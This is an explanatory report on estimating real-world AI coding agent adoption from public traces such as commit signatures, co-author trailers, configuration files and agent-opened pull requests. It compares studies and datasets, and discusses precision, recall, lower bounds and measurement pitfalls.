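# Measuring the real-world use of AI agents from public digital traces

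## What counts as agent use and how it leaves a trace

AI agents are systems built on language models, which are programs that read and produce text. Agents carry out tasks over several steps by calling other software, with limited human direction. A coding agent, for example, might read a project's files, change some, run the tests and return the result. The companies that run the models can see this activity in their logs, but outsiders mostly cannot. Researchers and governments therefore estimate agent use by counting traces, the records that an agent leaves in public or disclosed data when someone installs, configures or uses it. Published estimates for the same period range from about 4% to over 70%, partly because "use" can mean several things.

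### Agents, chatbots and code completion

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop to fulfil a goal and has access to tools. A tool is a function that other software performs at the model's request, such as searching files or querying a database, and the request is called a tool call. A program called the harness sends the model the task and checks its reply for tool calls. If there is one, the harness runs the tool, sometimes after asking the user for permission, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as finished.

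A plain chatbot only replies, while an agent can also act in the outside world. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) gives the examples of sending an email or placing a trade, where a language model alone could only draft a letter or recommend a stock. The same product can support both kinds of use. ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive once the user enables a tool for it, so a count of ChatGPT users mixes the two. Stein notes that user surveys often fail to separate them too.

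In code completion, an older form of AI help for programmers, a model suggests the next line or block from some of the surrounding code, and the developer accepts it or keeps typing. Accepted suggestions enter the file under the developer's name, and Robbes and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to tell afterwards that a model wrote them. Agents are easier to detect because they often record and submit their own changes.

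Even so, the finished code may not show whether someone used an agent or autocompletion. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed change to an open-source media player that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI tools only for autocompletion, and none of the commits carried an agent's signature.

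### One task, from instruction to merged code

Suppose a developer wants to fix an online shop that prints delivery dates in the wrong format. The shop's code is in a repository, a folder of files together with the history of changes to them. GitHub is the most common site for hosting repositories, which can be public or private.

The developer first installs an agent, perhaps from a package registry, an online collection of ready-made software that programmers can download. Two large registries are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Registries count each download, which leaves a trace. They also count downloads of MCP servers, programs that offer extra tools to agents. Stein uses npm and PyPI downloads to approximate use, but cannot observe whether any agent called the tools.

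The next trace is an agent configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which contains instructions for working on the project. Anyone can find this file if the developer saves it in a public repository, but often it isn't visible. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, *Claude Code settings*, distinguishes project settings, which the team shares through the repository, from local settings, which the tool keeps out of it. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with agent configuration or guidance files exclude all of them from the shared history.

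The developer now asks the agent to fix the date format on the delivery page. The model processes this instruction as tokens, which are units of text, often parts of words, that providers commonly use for billing. The agent searches for the right file, edits it, runs the tests, reads an error message and tries again. Each of these actions is a tool call, and each uses more tokens because the result goes back to the model. This stage produces the most detailed record of agent use, but nearly all of it stays private. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026), the May release notes for a code editor, describes a log that keeps a nested record of each request's model calls and tool calls, with their token counts. The user has to switch the log on and choose where to send it. OpenAI's agent Codex also keeps a detailed log and links to it from its public proposals, but the link works only for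 people with the right login.

Once the tests pass, the agent or the developer makes a commit, a saved change with an author, a time and a message. The agent may end the message with a co-author trailer, a line that credits it as a second author and is one of several kinds of agent signature. The commit sits on a branch, a separate line of work whose name can also identify the agent. For example, Codex starts its branch names with "codex/" by default.

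The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commits into the project. Colleagues review it, perhaps ask for changes, and accept it. Many teams finish with a squash merge, which condenses the pull request into a single commit. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared commits with pull requests and found that squash merges erase the credit given to agents such as Codex and Cursor from the commit record. The shop's main history may then show an ordinary commit under the developer's name, while the closed pull request still shows that an agent was used.

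If the developer had instead asked an agent to email the affected customers, there would be no commit or pull request, only records in private mailboxes and on the provider's servers. Most office work leaves its records in private places like these, so public traces reveal much more about agent use in software than about anything else.

### Four meanings of "deployment"

A company that has "deployed" agents may only have made them available. Availability means people could use an agent or a tool. Adoption means a person, project or firm uses agents at all. Intensity is how much of an adopter's activity agents carry out, and autonomy is how far the agents work without human direction during a task.

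Availability, adoption and the share of work done by agents can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical firm buys licences for all 1,000 of its programmers, 300 of them ever use the agent, and the agent makes 20% of those 300 people's commits. Availability is 100% and adoption is 30%. If all the programmers commit equally often, the agent makes 6% of the firm's commits. The firm could accurately cite any of these three numbers in a press release, but we can't tell from them whether the programmers approved every step or left the agent unattended.

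Configuration files are mainly evidence of adoption, though inconclusive. Khosravani and Mockus found signs of Claude in the commits of 63.6% of the projects that had a Claude configuration file. The rest may use Claude without signing commits, or may have set it up and forgotten about it. Similarly, Robbes and colleagues found no signs of agents in the commits of more than 40% of the projects that showed any sign of them. Among projects with signed commits, the number ranged from a handful to the majority of commits, so counting adopters hides most of the variation in how heavily projects use agents.

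Autonomy is harder to observe. Stein points out that it depends on how people configure a system rather than on which tools it has. Claude Code, for example, can ask permission before each sensitive step or work through many steps from one prompt. Some configuration files record these permissions, which gives researchers a clue, but a commit contains only the end result.

### The measurement chain

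The path from agent activity to a published count has several leaks, and it helps to write them down as one formula:

**observed traces = true agent actions × share that is public × share that is labelled × share that the method detects + false positives**

Each share applies to the commits left after the previous step. Suppose agents make 1,000 commits in a month. If 10% are in public repositories, 100 remain. If 60% of those carry a signature, 60 remain. A search that finds 95% of the signed commits and has no false positives returns 57 of the original 1,000.

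In principle, one can estimate the total number of agent commits by dividing 57 by 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.95, but nobody knows these shares well. If the public share were 5% instead of 10%, the same 57 traces would imply 2,000 agent commits, and at 20% they would imply 500. Private projects may also differ from public ones. Robbes and colleagues suggest that open-source contributors, who may have to pay for their own subscriptions, may use agents less than developers whose employers pay.

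The labelled share also differs between products. Claude Code signs its commits unless the user changes the setting. According to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, Codex adds a co-author trailer only if the user enables a separate feature, which the sample lists as off. A Claude Code user and a Codex user with identical habits could therefore leave very different numbers of signed commits. Users of any agent can disable the marks it leaves, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agent adoption on GitHub.

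A bigger problem for measuring trends is that the labelled share can change suddenly. With the same 1,000 commits and other shares as before, if only 30% of public agent commits carried a signature in the first month, the expected count would be 28.5. If the vendor turned signatures on by default in the second month and the labelled share rose to 60%, the expected count would double to 57 even though agent use had not changed.

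In March 2026, GitHub (2026) listed co-author credit for commits with AI-generated code among Visual Studio Code's new features. On 29 April the editor began adding its AI assistant, Copilot, as a co-author by default, according to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026). The new default covered chat as well as agent workflows, so the credit did not necessarily mean that an agent had been used. Developers then complained that it was appearing on commits for which they had not used Copilot, and Microsoft reversed the change in the next version, according to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*. That version came out a week later. Horikawa and colleagues count changes to this default in three consecutive releases.

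The episode changed two terms of the formula by raising the share of real AI work that carried a label and adding false positives. A researcher with only the number of Copilot trailers could not distinguish either effect from a rise in use.

### Precision, recall and lower bounds

Precision is the share of detected cases that are truly agent activity. Recall is the share of true agent activity that a method detects. If the search in the example returned 60 commits, of which 57 came from agents, its precision would be 95%. Its recall would be 95% if the target were signed public commits, 57% if it were all public agent commits, and 5.7% if it were all agent commits anywhere. A reader could mistake a correctly reported recall of 95% for the share of all agent commits detected.

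Precision is much easier to check than recall, because researchers can inspect a sample of what they detected. Khosravani and Mockus labelled 495 items by hand to do this. They also noted whether the agent had produced the whole commit or was only listed as co-author on a human's commit, since a correctly detected signature does not prove that the agent did most of the work. Measuring recall would have required a list of the agent activity they missed, and no such list exists. They could compare their detection methods with one another, but they describe absolute recall as unknown.

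This is why researchers usually present counts of signatures as a lower bound on the true total, which is valid as long as false positives are fewer than missed cases. That seems a safe assumption for most signatures, but it is weaker where a default setting credits an assistant for human work. A lower bound on the level of use also does not show whether use is growing. In the doubling example, 28.5 and 57 are both valid lower bounds on 1,000, but the growth between them is an artefact.

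Unsigned agent commits are hard to identify from their content, judging by a test Horikawa and colleagues ran on commits from 1,226 repositories. They took commits with known agent signatures, hid the signatures, and trained classifiers to tell those commits from the rest. Agents made 5.9% of the commits in the test. The most precise classifier on the full test set had a recall of 49.7% and a precision of only 33.2%.

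At those rates, the classifier would catch about 293 of the 590 agent commits in a batch of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 590 others. Counting the flags would therefore give 883 and overstate agent activity by half. Precision is low largely because agent commits are rare. If agents made half of all commits, the same error rates would give a precision of about 89%. The classifier's real precision may also be higher than measured, because the test counts every commit without a recognised signature as "human", and some of the apparent mistakes may be unsigned agent work.

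### What the percentage is a percentage of

The agent share of commits can mislead, even when the count of agent commits is right, if the denominator leaves out projects that have none. Khosravani and Mockus report that AI-attributed commits grew from 1.6% of activity, excluding conventional bots, in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. They calculated this within the 315,426 projects that had at least one AI-attributed commit during the period they examined. If, hypothetically, those projects produced a quarter of all commits and the others really had no agent activity, the overall share in March would be about 1.7%.

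It is also easy to overlook how repositories were selected when interpreting adoption figures. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) reports at least one AI-co-authored commit in 71.6% of 4,738 repositories. The dataset included these repositories because they already had configurations for AI coding tools, so the figure should not be used as an estimate for software projects in general.

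The choice of unit matters at least as much. In the data that Horikawa and colleagues collected for June 2025 to August 2026, 906 of the 1,226 repositories (74%) contain a signed Claude Code commit. Based on the same signatures, Claude Code made 5% of all commits in those repositories over the same period. The 74% figure counts a repository with one signed commit the same as one with thousands, and it is high partly because the researchers chose only repositories where an agent had already opened a pull request.

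## Agent signatures in commit metadata

Every commit has an author name, an email address and a message, and an agent can leave its signature in any of them. Researchers can count these signatures by scanning a stored copy of many projects' histories, which lets them combine several detection methods and inspect the results. A quicker way is to search GitHub for a signature and note the number of hits.

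### Four types of trace

Khosravani and Mockus based their census on World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other hosting sites. They merged copies of the same project so that each project counted once, and sorted agents into four types by where their traces appear. The examples below come from the archive's December 2024 snapshot.

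| Type | Where the trace is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: bot account | The author's email address belongs to the agent | OpenHands, 7,972 commits |
| B: message signature | The commit message contains a standard phrase or trailer | Replit, 385,668 commits |
| C: author-name suffix | The developer's name has the tool's name attached | Aider, 25,215 commits |
| D: configuration file only | The project has a settings file for the agent, but almost no signed commits | GitHub Copilot, 92,276 projects |

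A bot account is the easiest trace to detect, because the agent always commits from the same address. Replit, a website for building apps, automatically commits generated code with a standard message. Aider, a tool that runs in a terminal, adds "(aider)" to the developer's own name. The World of Code archive normally merges the different spellings of a developer's name into one identity, which would turn "Jane Smith (aider)" into "Jane Smith", so the researchers searched the original names. They found 355 Aider users this way, but only four Aider configuration files in the archive.

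The types describe traces, so a product can move between them. Copilot signed fewer than 0.5% of commits in the December 2024 snapshot. By the October 2025 snapshot, its new cloud agent had made 1,127,201 commits under its own identity, more than any other agent in the archive.

### The thirtyfold gap

Claude Code shows most clearly how many commits a researcher can miss by checking only one field. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for Anthropic's address in the author field found 28,154 commits. A search of commit messages for Claude's co-author trailer or the line "Generated with Claude Code" found 821,824 more. Khosravani and Mockus give a combined total of 850,157, about 30 times the author-field count. (The two counts sum to 179 fewer, a negligible difference.) In the April 2026 snapshot, the ratio was 25 to 1.

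The paper's abstract generalises from this result and describes estimates based on any single signal as too low by at least the same factor. The paper's own numbers don't support that. Another 21,971 commits carried both marks, so a search of the messages alone would have found about 843,800 commits, or 99% of the union. The thirtyfold gap comes from searching the author field, which is the wrong field for Claude Code. The author field works well for Devin, which commits from its own account.

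The choice of field can also hide growth. In *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, Nesbitt (2026) scanned a year of commits in 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages. Commits that listed an agent as the author made up 0.40% of the total in August 2025 and 0.41% in July 2026. Over the same period, the share of commits that declared an AI assistant, mostly in a trailer, rose from 0.08% to 4.92%. Comparing only bot accounts at the start and end of the year would therefore have shown almost no change. Some public trackers count only bot accounts, including Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*, which presents its numbers as a lower bound.

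### Why the union is still a lower bound

The union contains only commits with at least one mark the researchers knew to look for. It leaves out commits from developers who turned the signature off, commits that lost it in a squash merge, and commits by agents that never add one.

The overlap between two search methods can sometimes show roughly how many commits both missed. The message search found 78% of the commits that had Claude as their author. If it also found 78% of all Claude Code commits, the true total would be 843,800 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.08 million. But this estimate assumes that the signature in the message and Claude's name in the author field appear independently of each other, and they don't. Developers who turn the signature off and commit under their own names leave neither mark, so the overlap can't show how many such commits there are.

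The wording of pull requests hints that unsigned agent work is common. Louis Abraham, whose analysis hrbrmstr (2026) quoted on Mastodon in August, sorted GitHub pull requests since 2025 into eight groups by vocabulary. One group appeared only in 2026, and its typical words resemble those of coding agents. It made up 45% of the pull requests attributed to humans in the latest month. This is weak evidence about who wrote the code, since a developer may ask a model to write only the description, and people can pick up a model's vocabulary. Still, if even a fifth of that group were agent work, it would make up 9% of the pull requests attributed to humans that month.

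### Checking the detectors

Khosravani and Mockus hand-labelled random samples of what each method had detected. The sample sizes they list add up to 485 rather than the stated 495. The table gives the precision for each type, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Type | October 2025 snapshot | April 2026 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| A: bot account | 100% (96.0–100), 92 labels | 100% (96.0–100), 92 labels |
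| B: message signature | 75.0% (64.5–83.2), 80 labels | 90.5% (83.0–94.9), 95 labels |
| C: author-name suffix | 78.9% (63.7–88.9), 38 labels | 86.8% (72.7–94.2), 38 labels |
| D: configuration file | no test | 92.0% (81.2–96.8), 50 labels |

The paper uses Wilson intervals, which suit small samples and rates near 100%. All 92 labels for bot accounts were correct, so the simplest textbook formula would give an interval of zero width, even though 92 correct labels can't prove that the method never fails. When every label is correct, the lower end of a Wilson interval is n ÷ (n + 1.96²), where n is the number of labels. Here that is 92 ÷ 95.84, or 96.0%.

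The 75% for message signatures is an average over agents that the researchers sampled separately, aiming for 30 labels for some and 8 for others. An agent with few commits can therefore count as much in the average as one with many, so the figure does not imply that a quarter of the 850,157 Claude Code commits are mistakes. Some errors were also specific to one pattern. A search for authors named Claude returned people with that name. None of the eight commits sampled from the first snapshot came from the agent, and only four of the eight from the second did.

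The labelling also showed that the search for Replit's commits had missed almost all of them. The researchers had searched for the phrase "Generated by Replit", which matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot, only one of them genuine. Replit was also using a trailer that begins "Replit-Commit-Author:", and adding it to the search raised the count to 312,705. The original phrase had supposedly matched all 385,668 Replit commits in the December 2024 snapshot. The paper does not explain why it worked so well there, and the researchers could not check because they no longer had that data.

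This correction explains part of the apparent improvement in precision between the snapshots, because the first Replit sample used the old pattern and the second used the new one. Without Replit, the precision of message signatures rose from 77.6% to 86.2%, and the intervals overlap.

The first search pattern for Codex, "codex", was too broad because it also matched people's commits about unrelated repositories and data fields with that name. A stricter pattern, which requires "Generated by Codex" or "codex-cli", matched 843 commits in October 2025 and 731 in April 2026. These counts are low because Codex submits its work mostly through pull requests, so they are a poor measure of how many people use it.

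The researchers also guessed that Cursor, an AI code editor, adds its name to the author's, but their search found no matches. A result like this can go out of date quickly. According to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a report from a commercial index of coding agents, Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026. It then signed roughly a million a month through the spring in one format, and later switched to another. A researcher who kept searching for the spring format would have recorded a collapse in Cursor use when only the signature had changed.

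### Written by an agent, or only touched by one

Khosravani and Mockus judged that 7 (4.8%) of the 146 message signatures that proved genuine were on commits written by a human with an agent as co-author. They classed the other 95.2% as primarily the agent's work. But they advise readers to treat all these commits as "agent-touched" and warn that the 4.8% may not hold for the full set.

That caution is justified, because the labellers worked mainly from the commit message and a link to the project. Neither shows how much a developer rewrote before saving the commit, or how closely they directed the agent. The author field doesn't show this either. In about 97% of the Claude Code commits from October 2025, Claude appears only in the message and the author field contains another name. With Copilot's cloud agent, Copilot is the author and the person who assigned the task is the co-author, as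 GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains. The author field can therefore differ even when two developers give the two agents identical instructions and accept identical code.

Commits also differ in size. In a small sample from projects that use OpenHands, the agent's commits added a median of 52 lines and human commits added 28, so the agent's share of commits would understate its share of new lines. Counting Replit's commits overstates the number of tasks, because Replit saves a commit after each prompt and a user might need twenty prompts to finish one feature.

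### Comparing one snapshot with the next

Each World of Code snapshot covers more repositories than the one before, so the number of agent commits can rise without any change in how people work. The newest commits are also incomplete, because the archive takes time to copy them. In April 2026, the last month of the latest snapshot, agent and human commits both fell by about half. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this drop to a partial month of data and end their series in March.

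A percentage is safer than a count here if the missing commits are as likely to come from agents as the rest, but they may not be. In a sample of 100 projects with Copilot configuration files, the researchers found a large cluster that had added the file within a week of the first commit. If new projects are quicker to use agents and slower to enter the archive, figures for the latest months will understate the agents' share.

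The snapshots also cover periods of different lengths. Claude Code has 850,157 commits in one, which covers about eight months from the product's launch, and 886,122 in the next, which covers five months. The total rose by 4%, while the monthly average rose by 67%, from about 106,000 to 177,000. The second average would be higher if the April data were complete.

The census includes only projects with at least one agent commit, which also makes its rise from 1.6% to 6.7% look steeper. A project that first used an agent in March still adds its human commits to December's total, which lowers the starting percentage.

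### Counting with GitHub's search

GitHub lets anyone search public commits by text and date. To estimate Claude Code's share of public commits in a given week, one can divide the number of results for "Co-authored-by: Claude" by the total number of public commits that week. This method doesn't require an archive or waiting for a new snapshot.

O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) published the best-known estimate of this share on 5 February 2026 in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote that Claude Code was authoring 4% of public GitHub commits and forecast a much higher share by the end of the year. They gave no search string or total with the figure. For the reasons above, a signature also doesn't establish that Claude Code authored a commit.

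Conffab's *Damn Claude, that’s a lot of commits*, a summary of a post by Paul Kinlan, reports 27.7 million public commits for the week of 29 September 2025. Claude Code accounted for 180,000 of them, or about 0.7%. In the week of 16 March 2026, it accounted for 2.6 million out of 57.8 million, or 4.5%. All AI coding tools together made up roughly 5%.

These figures make 4% in early February plausible, but they fit less well with the 135,000 commits a day that news reports often cite with the SemiAnalysis estimate. If the weekly total in February was between Kinlan's two figures, 4% would be 158,000 to 330,000 commits a day. The two estimates probably use different totals.

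Kinlan's total commit count more than doubled in under six months, which held the percentage down. Had it stayed at 27.7 million, the same 2.6 million commits would have made up 9.4%. Signed Claude Code commits account for about 8% of the increase in the total. The rest could come from unsigned agents, ordinary bots or people, which can't be told apart by signature.

Kinlan's data for a single week in March include about three times as many Claude Code commits as the census found in World of Code from December to April. World of Code's incomplete coverage of new repositories probably explains much of the difference, and the census also removes copies of projects. Whatever the cause, the census is better suited to comparing detection methods than to estimating how many agent commits exist.

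GitHub search returns only approximate counts for large queries. *The AI coding tool index* (2026), a ranking based on such searches, reports that the same query for July 2026 returned about 9.5 million commits and then, seconds later, about 11 million. Its published figures are also inconsistent. It gives about 9.4 million Claude Code commits for all of July and 4.1 million for the week that ended on 1 August, a rate that would produce about 18 million in a month.

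Amplifying's *Methodology* warns of swings of 30 to 40% between runs. With a 30% error in the number of Claude Code commits, a true share of 4.5% could be measured as anything from about 3.2% to 5.9%, so a change of one percentage point between two months may be noise. The increase from about 130,000 commits a week in the summer of 2025 to about 4.1 million a year later is much too large to be explained by errors of this size.

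More recent figures suggest that growth in Claude Code's signed commits has slowed. A daily tracker by powerset-co put Claude Code's share at 4.79% in June 2026, close to Kinlan's figure for March. Amplifying counted 3.8 million commits with Claude's signature in the week of 23 November, slightly fewer than the index's estimate for late July. Commits on GitHub doubled in the four months to August, according to *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026). If public commits have doubled since March, 3.8 million would be about 3.3% of the total. Claude Code's signed share may therefore have fallen while its commits increased, though errors as large as those Amplifying describes could hide or exaggerate such a fall.

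Counts of activity by bot accounts avoid the sampling noise, and Amplifying labels some of them exact, but they can still be unreliable. In its November data, pull requests from Copilot's agent and from Google's agent Jules each fell by at least 99% in four weeks, and in the latest week the agents had 249 and 30 commits, respectively. Users are unlikely to have almost completely abandoned two competing products in the same month, so a change in the accounts or in how Amplifying collects the data seems more likely. Amplifying's commentary treats Copilot's decline as real.

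No version of this method can detect work that doesn't end in a public commit. O'Laughlin and colleagues mention that SemiAnalysis's own analysts use Claude Code to make diagrams from large datasets. The 4% doesn't include this use outside software development, even though Claude Code is the product they were counting.

### Fifteen projects, or five thousand

RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* reports a much lower figure than the GitHub-wide estimates. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, examined about 24,000 commits from the first half of 2026 in 15 important open-source projects. Less than 1% listed an agent as author or an AI tool in a co-author trailer. Two projects accounted for 73% of the commits with these markers, and almost half the projects had none.

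RedMonk presents this as a lower bound and notes that its data omit commits that developers later overwrote or squashed. It also favoured projects written in C, an older programming language, so that large and small projects would be comparable. It could not tell whether the recent increase came from greater use of the tools or from tools starting to add signatures to commits.

Nesbitt repeated the analysis with RedMonk's 15 projects and then with his larger set, using RedMonk's two signatures and a longer list that includes "Assisted-By" trailers and the formats of particular tools. He excluded merge commits, which only join branches.

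| Projects | Signatures | Commits | Share with a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 | RedMonk's two | 17,323 | 0.54% |
| RedMonk's 15 | Longer list | 17,323 | 1.05% |
| 5,682 repositories | RedMonk's two | 308,354 | 3.57% |
| 5,682 repositories | Longer list | 308,354 | 4.13% |

Using the longer list raises the figure by about half a percentage point in either set of projects, while using the larger set raises it by about three. Nesbitt attributes the difference to the many smaller, newer and company-run repositories in his sample. RedMonk's figure is therefore low mostly because of which projects it chose.

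His monthly data also help with the question that RedMonk left open. Claude Code trailers rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026, and the number of repositories with them rose from 39 to 190. Cursor's trailers rose only from 1 to 48 and Copilot's from 1 to 2, so developers had not become more open about AI in general. Claude Code had not just begun to sign commits either, since the census found hundreds of thousands of its signatures from 2025. More use is the likelier explanation, and Nesbitt points out that Anthropic released two new models in February.

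A larger sample introduces its own errors. One package in Nesbitt's set, a nine-year-old utility, listed an old GitHub address that now leads to an unrelated cryptocurrency project. Without checking the repository's permanent ID, he would have credited the utility with 3,135 commits, 273 of them with AI signatures. He also had to filter the "Assisted-By" trailers, because developers also use them to thank people.

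Even in the larger set, the average describes few projects. Over the year to July 2026, the median active repository had no signed AI commits, and ten repositories supplied 40.8% of the total. Packages for Microsoft's .NET platform had a share of 6.84%, the highest of any large group. When Nesbitt removed the repositories belonging to Microsoft and its product teams, the share fell to 0.88%.

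## Pull requests opened by agents

Counting commits misses most of the work of agents such as Codex, which often deliver a finished task as a pull request. GitHub keeps the pull request's author, branch name and description after a project merges or rejects it. A pull request also corresponds more closely to a single task than a commit does. But many people who program alone commit changes directly and never open pull requests, and most agent work outside software doesn't involve them.

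### Recognising an agent's pull request

The clearest sign that an agent opened a pull request is the account that opened it. Devin, Jules and Copilot's cloud agent work through their own accounts or workflows, so Amplifying treats its counts of them as exact. A branch prefix such as "codex/" can also identify an agent, as can text in the description, such as a line crediting Claude Code.

Each of these marks can be missing. *AgenTag* (2026) points out that developers also run agents on their own computers and submit the results under their own accounts, so a search by account misses this work. Developers can also rename the branch or delete the line from the description. Of the 34 agents that Amplifying tracks, 12 leave no public mark that it can detect. Marks can also stop working. When Amplifying lost its original signal for Codex in November 2025, the agent seemed to vanish from the data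 until a replacement signal restored the series.

Classifiers can use the structure, commit messages and code of pull requests to tell known agents apart with high accuracy. But according to *AgenTag*, it is unclear whether the classifiers rely on an agent's habits or just on leftover markers, such as a standard template. Telling Codex from Devin is also easier than telling either from a person.

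### The AIDev dataset

Researchers who study agents' pull requests often start from AIDev, a public dataset described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents up to 1 August 2025, across 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers. For 33,596 of these pull requests, all in repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), it also includes reviews, comments and individual commits.

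AIDev finds agents through their accounts and signatures, so it mainly captures disclosed work, as *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) notes. Its labels also don't establish who wrote the code, so Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) call it "agent-attributed" in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*.

Codex opened 87% of the pull requests in AIDev, so an average over the whole dataset mostly describes Codex. A subset can have a very different mix of agents. Rahman and colleagues tracked the code from 2,802 merged pull requests, opened by both agents and people, in 215 of the repositories. Most of the code in this sample from agents working under supervision came from Copilot, although Codex opened 16 times as many pull requests as Copilot in the full dataset.

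### Why pull requests and commits disagree

Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev with their own census of commits, using the October 2025 snapshot.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census | Repositories in AIDev | Repositories in the census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 | 84,704 | 201 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 | 14,492 | 85,739 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 | 12,699 | 0 |
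| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 | 4,747 | 7,050 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 | 1,915 | 17,295 |

Codex opened by far the most pull requests but made almost none of the commits, while the reverse is true of Claude Code. However, the commit data cover a period about three months longer. This matters most for Copilot. According to Amplifying, Copilot's cloud agent makes about 2.2 commits per pull request, so its 1.13 million commits would correspond to about 510,000 pull requests, ten times the number in AIDev. The extra months probably explain much of that gap.

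Khosravani and Mockus restricted the Claude Code comparison to AIDev's period and found 7,102 repositories through commits. AIDev lacks 79% of these. It contains the other 1,490 or so, which means roughly 420 of its 1,915 Claude Code repositories must be missing from the commit search. For Codex, the commit search found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories in AIDev.

Codex doesn't sign its commits by default, so a commit search would usually miss them even after an ordinary merge, which keeps the original commits. The same was true of Cursor, which signed almost no commits before February 2026. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the missing Codex and Cursor commits to squash merges, which can strip an agent's signature from a project's history while the pull request stays visible to AIDev, but this can only explain the loss of commits that were signed. Rejection explains a smaller part of the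 gap, since about 15% of recent Codex pull requests in Amplifying's data ended without a merge and their commits never reached the main history.

Agents that work through pull requests can still be detected from their commits. Khosravani and Mockus found Devin's commits in 3,657 of the repositories where AIDev records a Devin pull request, or 77% of them. Devin's commits are much easier to find because its name is in the author field.

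The ranking by pull requests has since reversed. In September 2025, Amplifying counted about 82,000 Codex pull requests a week and 7,700 with Claude Code's mark. In the week of 23 November 2026, it counted 286,000 for Codex and 1.9 million for Claude Code. Amplifying also publishes all-time totals, but these are out of date. It lists 4.2 million pull requests for Claude Code in both its August and December editions, though at the November rate Claude Code would open that many in just over two weeks.

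### The same agent, apparently doing different work

The two datasets also suggest different uses of agents. In AIDev, 43.0% of agents' pull requests add features, compared with 29.4% of people's. In the commit data, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits mention bug fixes, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. Khosravani and Mockus used different methods to classify the two datasets, so percentages from one can't be compared directly with those from the other.

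Devin allows a better test because both records contain many of its pull requests. Many developers begin a pull request's title with a label such as "feat" for a feature or "fix" for a repair, and the researchers applied the same classifier, based on these labels, to both records.

| Kind of work | Devin's pull requests | Devin's commits |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 45% | 21% |
| Fixes | 27% | 46% |

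They conclude that the way people deploy an agent largely determines whether its work looks like features or maintenance. The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. They acknowledge that they did not match the repositories. The pull requests also date from before August 2025 and the commits from December 2025 to April 2026, so Devin or its customers may have changed in between.

Whether a study counts pull requests or commits could also account for much of the difference. Suppose a pull request titled "feat: add export button" contains one commit that adds the button and two that fix errors found by the tests. A study of pull requests would count one feature, while a study of commits would count one feature and two fixes. Two such studies can therefore produce different results about what an agent does even if both classify their data correctly.

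### GitHub's own count

GitHub can count pull requests that outsiders never see. It released its annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), on 28 October. Agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The September count was 110 million, about six times the March count. GitHub noted that activity picked up around June, as models improved and agent tools spread, but did not attribute the increase to any single cause.

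*GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) explains that a pull request counts as started by an agent if its first draft came from an agent that GitHub could detect. GitHub describes the result as a minimum. Because the definition depends on who wrote the first draft, the 40% is not a share of code. A pull request would still count if a developer rewrote most of the agent's code before submitting it, but not if a developer wrote the first version and an agent then changed most of it during review.

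The share of pull requests opened by agents includes some that projects later reject, so it does not measure agents' share of accepted work. Even accepted pull requests may be merged without human review. Amplifying examined 268 merged agent pull requests in public repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars, and found that 44% had a human reviewer other than the author.

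EconoTimes reports that the activity totals in *Octoverse* "generally include" private repositories. This may not apply to the agent figures, but their size makes it very likely that it does. In late November, Amplifying's public counts for the six largest agents added up to about 2.3 million pull requests a week, or 10 million a month. GitHub's figure for September is 11 times that monthly total. Most repositories on GitHub are also private, according to heise's *GitHub*, a news article about the 2025 report.

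Agents can reach such a high share in private code. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work, has data from more than 1,300 companies and reports that agents open 48% of pull requests at its top adopters. The average across all the companies is presumably lower.

### The pull requests not attributed to agents

GitHub's percentages and counts give a rough total number of pull requests for each month. If the 110 million that agents started in September is six times the March figure, they started about 18.3 million in March. That was 17% of all pull requests, which implies a total of about 108 million. Agents' share in September was more than 40%, so the total that month was less than 275 million.

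| Pull requests | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Started by a detected agent | about 18 million | 110 million |
| All others | about 90 million | at most 165 million |
| Total | about 108 million | at most 275 million |

Pull requests with no detected agent therefore grew too, by as much as 84%, from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. Because of rounding, the March figure could be anywhere from about 80 to 101 million. The September figure would be 134 million if the agents' share was really 45%. Agents would need a share of 55% for the other pull requests not to have grown at all, and GitHub would be unlikely to describe 55% as "more than 40%".

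Claw Times (2026), relaying figures from the news site The Information, reports that agents opened more than 17 million pull requests in March, up from roughly 4 million in September 2025. This third-hand report supports the March estimate, but it may not be an independent check, since the figures could have come from GitHub.

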